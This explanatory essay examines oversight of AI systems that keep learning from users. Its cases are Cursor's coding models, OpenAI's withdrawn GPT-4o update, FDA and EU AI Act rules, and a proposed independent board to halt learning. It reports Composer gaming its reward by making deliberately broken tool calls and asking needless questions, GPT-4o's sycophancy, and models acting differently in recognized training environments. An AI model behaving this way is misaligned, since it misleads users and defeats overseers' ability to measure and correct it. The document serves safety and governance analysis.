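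Tab learns from whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Training therefore encourages the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

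The frequent releases are part of the training method, which improves a model using the results of that model's own suggestions. Once the weights change, the old results come from a different model, so the company has to release each new version to users to collect the data for the next update. This makes it harder to test each version carefully, because a week-long check before release would leave the training method without suitable new data for that week.

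The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same, since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$. The benefit to users was fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75.

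Composer, the larger model, carries out whole programming tasks with tools that read files and run commands. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) from users' sessions and treats the users' reactions as rewards. Cursor releases the new checkpoint if automated tests show no significant decline.

Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests of Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions. The model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The results come without sample sizes or margins of error. These measures reflect usefulness more than safety. For example, an edit with a hidden security flaw would count as a success if the programmer kept it.

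Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first was to make a broken tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken tool call, so Composer got no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

The trick worked because a broken call had no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A model with a 30% chance of success can expect $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ if it tries, so it does better by making a broken call. A penalty of −1 for broken calls makes trying the better choice again. Tab's reward also makes doing nothing better than a probable failure, which is useful in a model that interrupts people with suggestions, but not in one they have asked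 to do a job.

Cursor's rule of discarding broken examples resembles the Oralytics rule of not learning from garbled data. The rule was reasonable for Oralytics because its algorithm could only choose whether to send a message, which gave it no obvious way to garble the toothbrush data. Composer could produce the broken examples itself, so the same rule gave it a way to avoid penalties. An operator who borrows a safeguard from a simpler system should check whether the new system can learn to trigger it.

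Composer also gamed its reward by asking needless questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some questions are useful, but the reward did nothing to discourage asking too many. Cursor's monitoring showed that the share of responses with edits was falling, and the company changed the reward to stabilize that share. Jackson and colleagues say it would otherwise have dropped steeply. They don't report how long either behavior lasted or how many users it affected.

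A gate that compared each checkpoint only with the one before it might have missed this decline, as can happen with bio-creep. If each new version made 1% fewer edits than the previous one, the model would make 63% fewer after 100 versions, or about three weeks at Cursor's pace. A chart of the edit rate over many versions makes such a trend easy to see, provided someone is tracking that rate.

Learning from real users has some safety advantages. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models sometimes recognize a simulated training environment and behave differently in it. With real users, the company sees how the model behaves in actual work. But mistakes are also more serious. A company can let a model attempt a simulated task 128 times and throw away the bad attempts, whereas a user gets only one attempt and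 has to deal with the result. Cursor therefore teaches the model its main skills in simulation and releases it only once it is good.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who want working code complain when they don't get it. If the reward really measures what users want, they write, then earning more of it means being a better model. That is a big assumption, because while programmers can often run the code and see whether it works, people who ask for personal or medical advice may never find out that it was bad.

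SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, after Cursor had published these accounts (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor's product is now called Grok Build, according to an article published on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear whether SpaceX still retrains a live model every few hours.

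Cognition, another coding company, says its engineers interpret the feedback. Users complained that its code-checking model kept reporting bugs that weren't there. Engineers realized that the model had no efficient way to look up what the variables in the code meant. They built tools for this, added them to the product and the training setup, and retrained the model. A system that learned only from thumbs-down ratings might have learned to report fewer bugs, including fewer real ones.

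### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI had trained and tested this version before releasing it, rather than changing it continuously as people used it, but the training partly used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case therefore shows what can happen when a company trains a model on users' approval, which had already produced manipulative models in experiments.

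OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. The April version praised people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

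The update combined several changes, including the new reward from users' ratings and better use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control. A gate that tests changes one at a time can therefore let through a harmful combination, so the complete version needs its own test.

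OpenAI tested the complete version, and it passed. Its results on the company's stored tests of behavior were generally good, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged it. In Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

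Before each release, experienced staff at OpenAI talk to the new model to judge how it behaves, and some of them had warned that this version felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable results from tests and users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was weak because it measured approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattering people, the model will score better on a test of approval. A larger trial would only have measured approval more precisely. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that training hadn't rewarded, such as how often the model agreed with statements that were clearly wrong.

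The response was fairly quick:

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI started releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release was complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear |
| Late Sunday 27 | OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | The rollback began and took about 24 hours |

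Outsiders had also noticed the problem. VentureBeat (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was watching, but doesn't say how much public complaints influenced its decision.

Changing the instructions reached users sooner than replacing the model. For an operator who needs time to roll back safely, a quick partial fix makes sense as a first step. If the system updates every five hours, the operator would have to halt learning before doing either, because otherwise about five new versions could appear during a 24-hour rollback.

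*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second account, the company says it will add tests for sycophancy and let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even based on staff impressions when other results look good. OpenAI also planned an optional early trial for interested users, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Both accounts appeared within days of the rollback, so they show what OpenAI intended but not what it later did.

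Delaying the update because a few experts were uneasy would probably have done little harm, since the previous version still worked and OpenAI could have tested the new one further. Whether such unease should be enough to stop an update depends partly on how reliable it is, which one correct warning doesn't show. Judging that would require knowing how many earlier updates had also felt slightly off to someone but turned out to be fine. OpenAI could find out by recording its testers' doubts before every release and checking them later.

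### What operators' accounts can show

These accounts are good evidence that particular failures can happen. Composer really did learn to make broken tool calls, and a model that passed OpenAI's tests really was too flattering. The accounts can also show how people found a problem and what they did next:

| Problem | Who or what revealed it | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Tay's offensive tweets | Public tweets | Suspended about 16 hours after release |
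| Blank plans in Oralytics | Staff | By the next business day |
| Mixed-up participants in MiWaves | Not published | Within one day |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Not published | Not published |
| Composer's needless questions | Monitoring of its edit rate | Not published |
| GPT-4o's flattery | User feedback and staff monitoring | New instructions about two days after full release, rollback complete after about four |

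The operators appear to have relied on complaints, dashboards and simple checks, not on e-processes or a CUSUM. They found several of these problems much faster than the 29 days the assistant's CUSUM would need to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. But the statistical alarms are still needed. Tay's offensive tweets were public, and many GPT-4o users easily recognized the flattery. A small rise in bad medical advice would be much harder to notice, because each user sees only a few replies and may not know which are wrong.

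Published accounts can't show how often learning systems fail, because operators choose what to publish. Microsoft and OpenAI published explanations after the public had noticed the problem. Cursor described tricks that it had fixed, in an article that also promotes its training method. The accounts also omit failures that operators kept quiet about and failures that nobody has found. The undiscovered failures probably include many of the slow or narrow harms that are hardest to detect.

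Even a complete list of failures wouldn't give a failure rate. At its fastest pace, Cursor could release 1,752 versions of Composer a year. Jackson and colleagues present the two tricks only as examples, so finding just two among that many versions isn't evidence of a good record. We don't know how many other problems there were, how many versions each one affected, or how many people used those versions. A legal duty to report incidents would fill only part of this gap unless operators also had to report how many updates they released and how many people used them.

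How much detail outsiders get also depends on the operator. The programmer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomes the second as much more thorough and compares it to a good report on a service outage. The main facts about the tests and the overruled testers come from that second account. If OpenAI had stopped after the first, outsiders would have known that the model was too flattering, but not that some of its staff had sensed a problem before release.

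The health trials offer a better model. Trella and colleagues list every yellow problem, including minor ones and one they couldn't explain. The trials also have entries in a public registry, so outsiders can tell that they took place even if the results are disappointing. An AI company could publish a short entry for every update, with its release date, the harms it would monitor and the number of users. It could later add whether it kept the update or rolled it back.

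## Who has the power to stop a learning system

As far as is publicly known, Microsoft shut down Tay and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update without being ordered to. The operators of most AI systems that learn from users can halt learning at any moment, but outsiders still can't do so quickly. American regulators have some control over learning in medical devices. The EU has passed rules for learning systems more generally, but most of those rules don't apply yet.

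### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA long avoided the problem by keeping algorithms fixed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) calls such algorithms "locked" because the manufacturer couldn't modify them after approval. More precisely, a manufacturer generally has to apply again if a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*). This requirement keeps out bad updates but also delays good ones.

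The FDA reviews a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan as part of the application to sell a device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without applying again. The FDA proposed a version of this process in 2019 and got explicit authority for it from Congress in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

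According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them, and assess their impact. For example, a company that sells software for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays might want to retrain it every three months on images from new hospitals. Its plan could specify the test images, the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and what happens to a version that fails. The impact assessment could consider whether a version that does better on new scanners might do worse on children.

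A plan doesn't cover every change the manufacturer might later want to make. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. If the company wanted its pneumonia software to diagnose lung cancer, for instance, it would have to apply again.

Under the plan, the regulator in effect approves in advance the test that each new version must pass. The test's minimum standard should be fixed, because comparing each version only with the last would allow small declines in performance to accumulate, a problem known as bio-creep.

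A plan can include changes that software makes automatically, but it is unclear whether any authorized device learns from patients without a person releasing each version. Counting the devices with plans wouldn't answer this, because a manufacturer with a plan may retrain its model once a year and have staff check the result.

The FDA can order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious injury or death. But it doesn't watch each device's live results, and the proposals that Feng and colleagues discuss would have vendors lead the monitoring of their own products. Feng and colleagues argue that an independent body should lead it instead, perhaps by extending Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring the safety of drugs already in use. If several hospitals found that an algorithm had become much worse, the regulator could then suspend the algorithm's license.

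### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of medical devices. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. The Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after deployment, but sets limits on that learning.

One danger is a feedback loop, in which a system's biased outputs become part of the data it learns from. For example, a hiring system that rejects most applicants from one town will get little evidence that people from there can do the job. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

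The Act also has a version of a change control plan. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes that result from continued learning if the provider fixed them in advance and the original assessment covered them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from a Brussels research center whose members include Apple and Microsoft, stresses that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider therefore has a reason to define those limits broadly, so that fewer later changes need a new assessment. Regulators were still preparing guidelines on which changes need one when CERRE published the paper in June.

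A permitted change to one AI system can still cause harm through others that rely on it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that score to advise on anesthesia, and a third uses it to set the sensitivity of the ward's alarms. The first system's provider then retrains it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward alarms were designed around the old scores, so they may now work less well even though nobody has changed them. A plan for one system doesn't protect the others, and the hospital may be the only organization able to see the whole problem.

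The Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 155*, one purpose is to deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers must also report serious incidents immediately once they have established that the system probably caused them. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the final deadlines, which run from when the provider, or in some cases the organization using the system, learns of the incident:

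| Incident | Latest report | Updates in that time, at one every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 |
| A death | 10 days | 48 |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 9 |

Until the provider has told the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. This rule suits a system that changes only when someone changes it. A learning system could go through dozens of updates before the report is due, and it isn't clear whether the rule forbids them, since it covers investigations and these updates are routine. A provider can avoid this problem by first saving the version involved, along with its memory, instructions and tools.

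The EU AI Act gives several parties the power or duty to stop a high-risk system. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for the people who oversee the system. Under Article 26, an organization that uses a system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Article 20 requires a provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules. These provisions mainly cover stopping use. A hospital that presses the button stops its own copy, but the vendor may keep training the model on data from other hospitals.

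### What applies in December 2026

Almost none of these duties bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply to uses such as hiring and education from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

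Sources disagree about when the incident-reporting rules apply. The Future of Life Institute's page on Article 73 gives August 2, 2026, but *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives two later dates, in 2027 and 2028. The later dates seem right in practice. The new regulation didn't postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" don't apply until 2027 or 2028. The same reasoning applies to monitoring after release, for which the Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance and a template.

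Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether months of gradual learning would count as such a change, so a provider could release a learning system in November 2027 and argue that it had never changed the design.

The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act within the European Commission, already has some powers over chatbots. The new regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can inspect a company, demand access to its systems, order it to keep data, and restrict or withdraw a product. A company that refuses to comply can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Article 93 of the Act also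 lets the Commission ask a company to restrict or withdraw the underlying model.

But the office can enforce only rules that already apply, such as bans on certain uses and the duties of model developers. When a national authority asks it to look into a system, it has up to four months to say whether it will act. A system that updates every five hours would update about 580 times in that period. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

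### Who can halt learning inside an organization

Feng and colleagues want hospitals to set up units that monitor and maintain their AI systems, modeled on the teams that already work to improve care. Each unit would serve the whole hospital and include doctors, statisticians and computer staff. When an alarm sounded, the unit would look for the cause, tell the model's users how well it was performing, and arrange a correction or suspend the model if necessary.

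The hospital would have to agree with each vendor on who does what. A vendor can learn from many hospitals' data, but it has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product. A hospital that does everything itself can choose the measures that matter most to its patients, but it sees only its own cases. Feng and colleagues expect most hospitals to make local adjustments themselves and leave larger updates to the vendor. That seems sensible for updates, but the hospital should keep the power to suspend a model without the vendor's consent.

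AI companies' safety committees mainly deal with major releases. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal group advises the company's leadership on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The leadership decides, and the board can overrule the leadership. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left similar decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

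These arrangements give someone the authority to say no, but they suit a company that releases a new model every few months. When a product changes every five hours, no single release is important enough to bring before a board committee. A small rise in bad medical advice also wouldn't cross a threshold designed for biological weapons.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, a company has to assign responsibility for four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. It also has to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company could use this structure to name the person who can halt learning at any hour. But it can assign all four jobs to its own employees and directors,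 so the code doesn't create an outside check.

### What a monitoring board for AI would need

Medicine's data and safety monitoring boards have independent members and a charter. They have private access to the comparison between treatments, influence whether the trial continues, and are responsible for the people in it. Some of these features already exist for AI, but rarely together.

Some high-risk systems in the EU will need an outside assessment before release, and the AI Office can appoint independent experts to help it monitor companies. Neither arrangement gives outsiders regular access to a system's live results. An independent board for the assistant would need members with no shares in the company and no other work for it. They would also need fixed terms, so that the company couldn't replace them after an unwelcome decision. If the company paid them directly, they might still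 worry about being reappointed, so a regulator or industry fund could choose and pay them instead.

Change control plans come closest to a trial board's charter, because the manufacturer and regulator agree on tests before seeing the results. These plans mainly govern which updates a manufacturer can release, but a charter would also specify what evidence of harm should stop learning. For the assistant, it would define a seriously harmful reply, set the acceptable rate of such replies at 1%, specify the alarm and its error budget, and name the checkpoint to restore. The EU's template for monitoring plans could include fields for these details.

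The charter also has to account for updates that come too fast for the board to approve each version. The board would instead approve the gate and the alarm. At each meeting it could look at the harm rate over many versions, read a sample of harmful replies, and ask why updates had passed or failed.

Keeping interim results secret matters less for AI than for a drug trial if software assigns users to versions at random. Engineers also need to see harmful replies to fix their causes. Keeping the board's own test questions secret matters more, because a developer who knows them can improve the score without making the system safer.

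A board also needs an older version of the system to compare with the current one. Many companies run A/B tests, but these usually compare a new version with a recent one, and both may have inherited the same fault. An operator would have to keep some users on a frozen copy and save old checkpoints. The AI Office can order a company to keep data, but an order issued during an investigation can't recover a version the company has already deleted.

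A clinical trial's monitoring board only makes recommendations, but a sponsor that ignores them may have to justify itself to regulators, ethics committees and the doctors running the trial. An AI company that ignored a private warning from a similar board might face no consequences. Publishing such warnings would put some pressure on the company, though probably not enough if halting the system would cost it a lot of money.

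The company could halt learning at any time, but after an alarm it would need the board's agreement to resume. This seems better than giving the board complete control over the product, since its members don't run the service and may not understand the effects of switching it off. A contract could set this requirement, but the company could later change the contract, so for systems that can cause serious harm the requirement should probably be a license condition or a legal duty.

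Unlike most patients in clinical trials, users of an AI assistant may have accepted terms of service without realizing that the system learns from them. Article 61 of the AI Act generally requires informed consent for pre-release tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that companies also test new versions in products already released, sometimes by asking users to opt in. How the Act applies to these tests is less clear, and general-purpose models seem to have no equivalent testing route.

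Nobody could give meaningful consent to 1,752 separate updates a year. An operator could instead explain the learning process and its limits, ask people to accept it, and offer a frozen version to anyone who refuses. The operator would still have to choose the comparison group at random from those who agreed, because the cautious people who refuse may ask different questions from everyone else.

Consent also can't protect people who never use the system. If a doctor follows an assistant's bad advice, the patient suffers and may not know that an assistant was involved. To count harm to such people, the board would have to check what happened after some replies, as well as judge the text.

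### Is an outside board worth having?

The main reason for an outside board is that the operator has a stake in whether learning stops. Halting it may cost the operator money, and its staff may have spent months on the updates. An outsider with no release date to meet might have given more weight to some OpenAI testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. A board could also compare results from several companies and notice problems they share.

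The GPT-4o example is limited, however, because OpenAI began to reverse the update within days, sooner than most boards would have met. A board would probably be more useful when harm grows slowly, when few users can recognize it, or when a company wants to restart learning before it understands what went wrong.

One objection to a board is its cost. Suppose five members each spent one day a month on the assistant, or 60 working days a year in total. Labeling 100 replies a day, at five minutes each, would take reviewers about 380 eight-hour days a year. The board would therefore need less than a sixth of the time spent on labeling, which any serious alarm requires anyway. A small company might still struggle to pay for both, but several companies could share a board, and a low-risk product might need only one independent monitor, as some small trials do.

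Companies may also object that a board would learn their secrets. Drug companies have the same concern, and their boards work under confidentiality agreements. Users' conversations are a harder problem because they can contain medical details or other people's names. Reviewers could remove identifying details before the board sees the conversations, but some harms are hard to judge without that context.

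Finding independent experts may be the most serious difficulty. Many people who understand how the largest models learn work for the companies that build them, or hope to. Strict independence rules could exclude most of the people who know the subject best. But a board for the assistant would mostly judge whether replies hurt people and whether the statistics are sound. Doctors and statisticians can do that, and an independent engineer could explain the training method without a vote.

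There is little direct evidence on whether boards would make good decisions about halting learning systems, and even in medicine it is hard to tell whether boards decide well. A regulator could start with a few systems and require each board to record its decisions and reasons, so that others could later see which halts were justified.

### Let software halt learning and people restart it

Splitting the job between software and a board makes sense because a board meets too slowly to raise the alarm, and software is poorly suited to deciding whether it is safe to continue. When the evidence crosses the limit in the charter, software would immediately stop further updates, save the current version and alert the operator's staff. For severe harms, it would also switch users to a tested fallback. The board, or one member on call, would then decide when learning could resume.

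False alarms would take up little of the assistant's learning time. With the limit of $\ln 100{,}000$ and 100 labels a day, its CUSUM gives a false alarm no more than once every 1,000 days on average. If each one stopped learning for two weeks, the assistant would lose less than 1.5% of its learning time. The loss would matter more if learning were quickly reducing some other harm, so the member on call should be able to restart learning early when an alarm is obviously false.

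The charter could set different conditions for resuming, depending on what the investigation found:

| Finding | What happens to learning | What users get |
|---|---|---|
| New labels show that the harm rate never rose | Resumes, and the alarm restarts | The current version |
| Learning made the system more harmful | Restarts from an earlier checkpoint, after the operator fixes the feedback that caused the harm | The earlier checkpoint |
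| Users' requests changed, and the frozen copy got worse too | Can resume if the learning version is doing better than the frozen copy | A restricted service until the harm rate is acceptable |
| Nobody can find the cause | Continues only in tests that don't reach users | An older checkpoint or other tested fallback |

The decision to resume after a halt should depend on a new test of the proposed version, using replies that users never see. The labels that set off the alarm tend to exaggerate the harm, and a few quiet days after the halt may be luck. If the proposed version's true harm rate is 1%, showing that the rate is below 2%, with a 5% chance of error, takes about 960 labels on average. That is about ten days' work at the usual pace, or two days if extra reviewers label 500 replies a day.

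An operator eager to restart could keep submitting new versions until one passed. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is too harmful, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is about 40%. The charter should therefore set a single error budget for all attempts after a halt, so that each failure makes the next test stricter.

A version that passes could then serve 10% of users for a while. If the test was wrong and the version's harm rate is really 2%, it would give about 10 extra harmful replies a day, instead of the 100 it would give if it served everyone. The operator could increase the version's share of users in steps agreed in advance, with a new alarm running from the start.

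If the board couldn't agree or missed its deadline, learning would stay halted. This would give the company a good reason to provide information promptly, since delay would prolong the halt. It could also lead a cautious board to postpone every difficult decision, because members are more likely to be blamed for a harmful update than for a missed improvement. The board should therefore have to give written reasons for continuing a halt as well as for ending one, including an estimate of the harm that further learning might have prevented.
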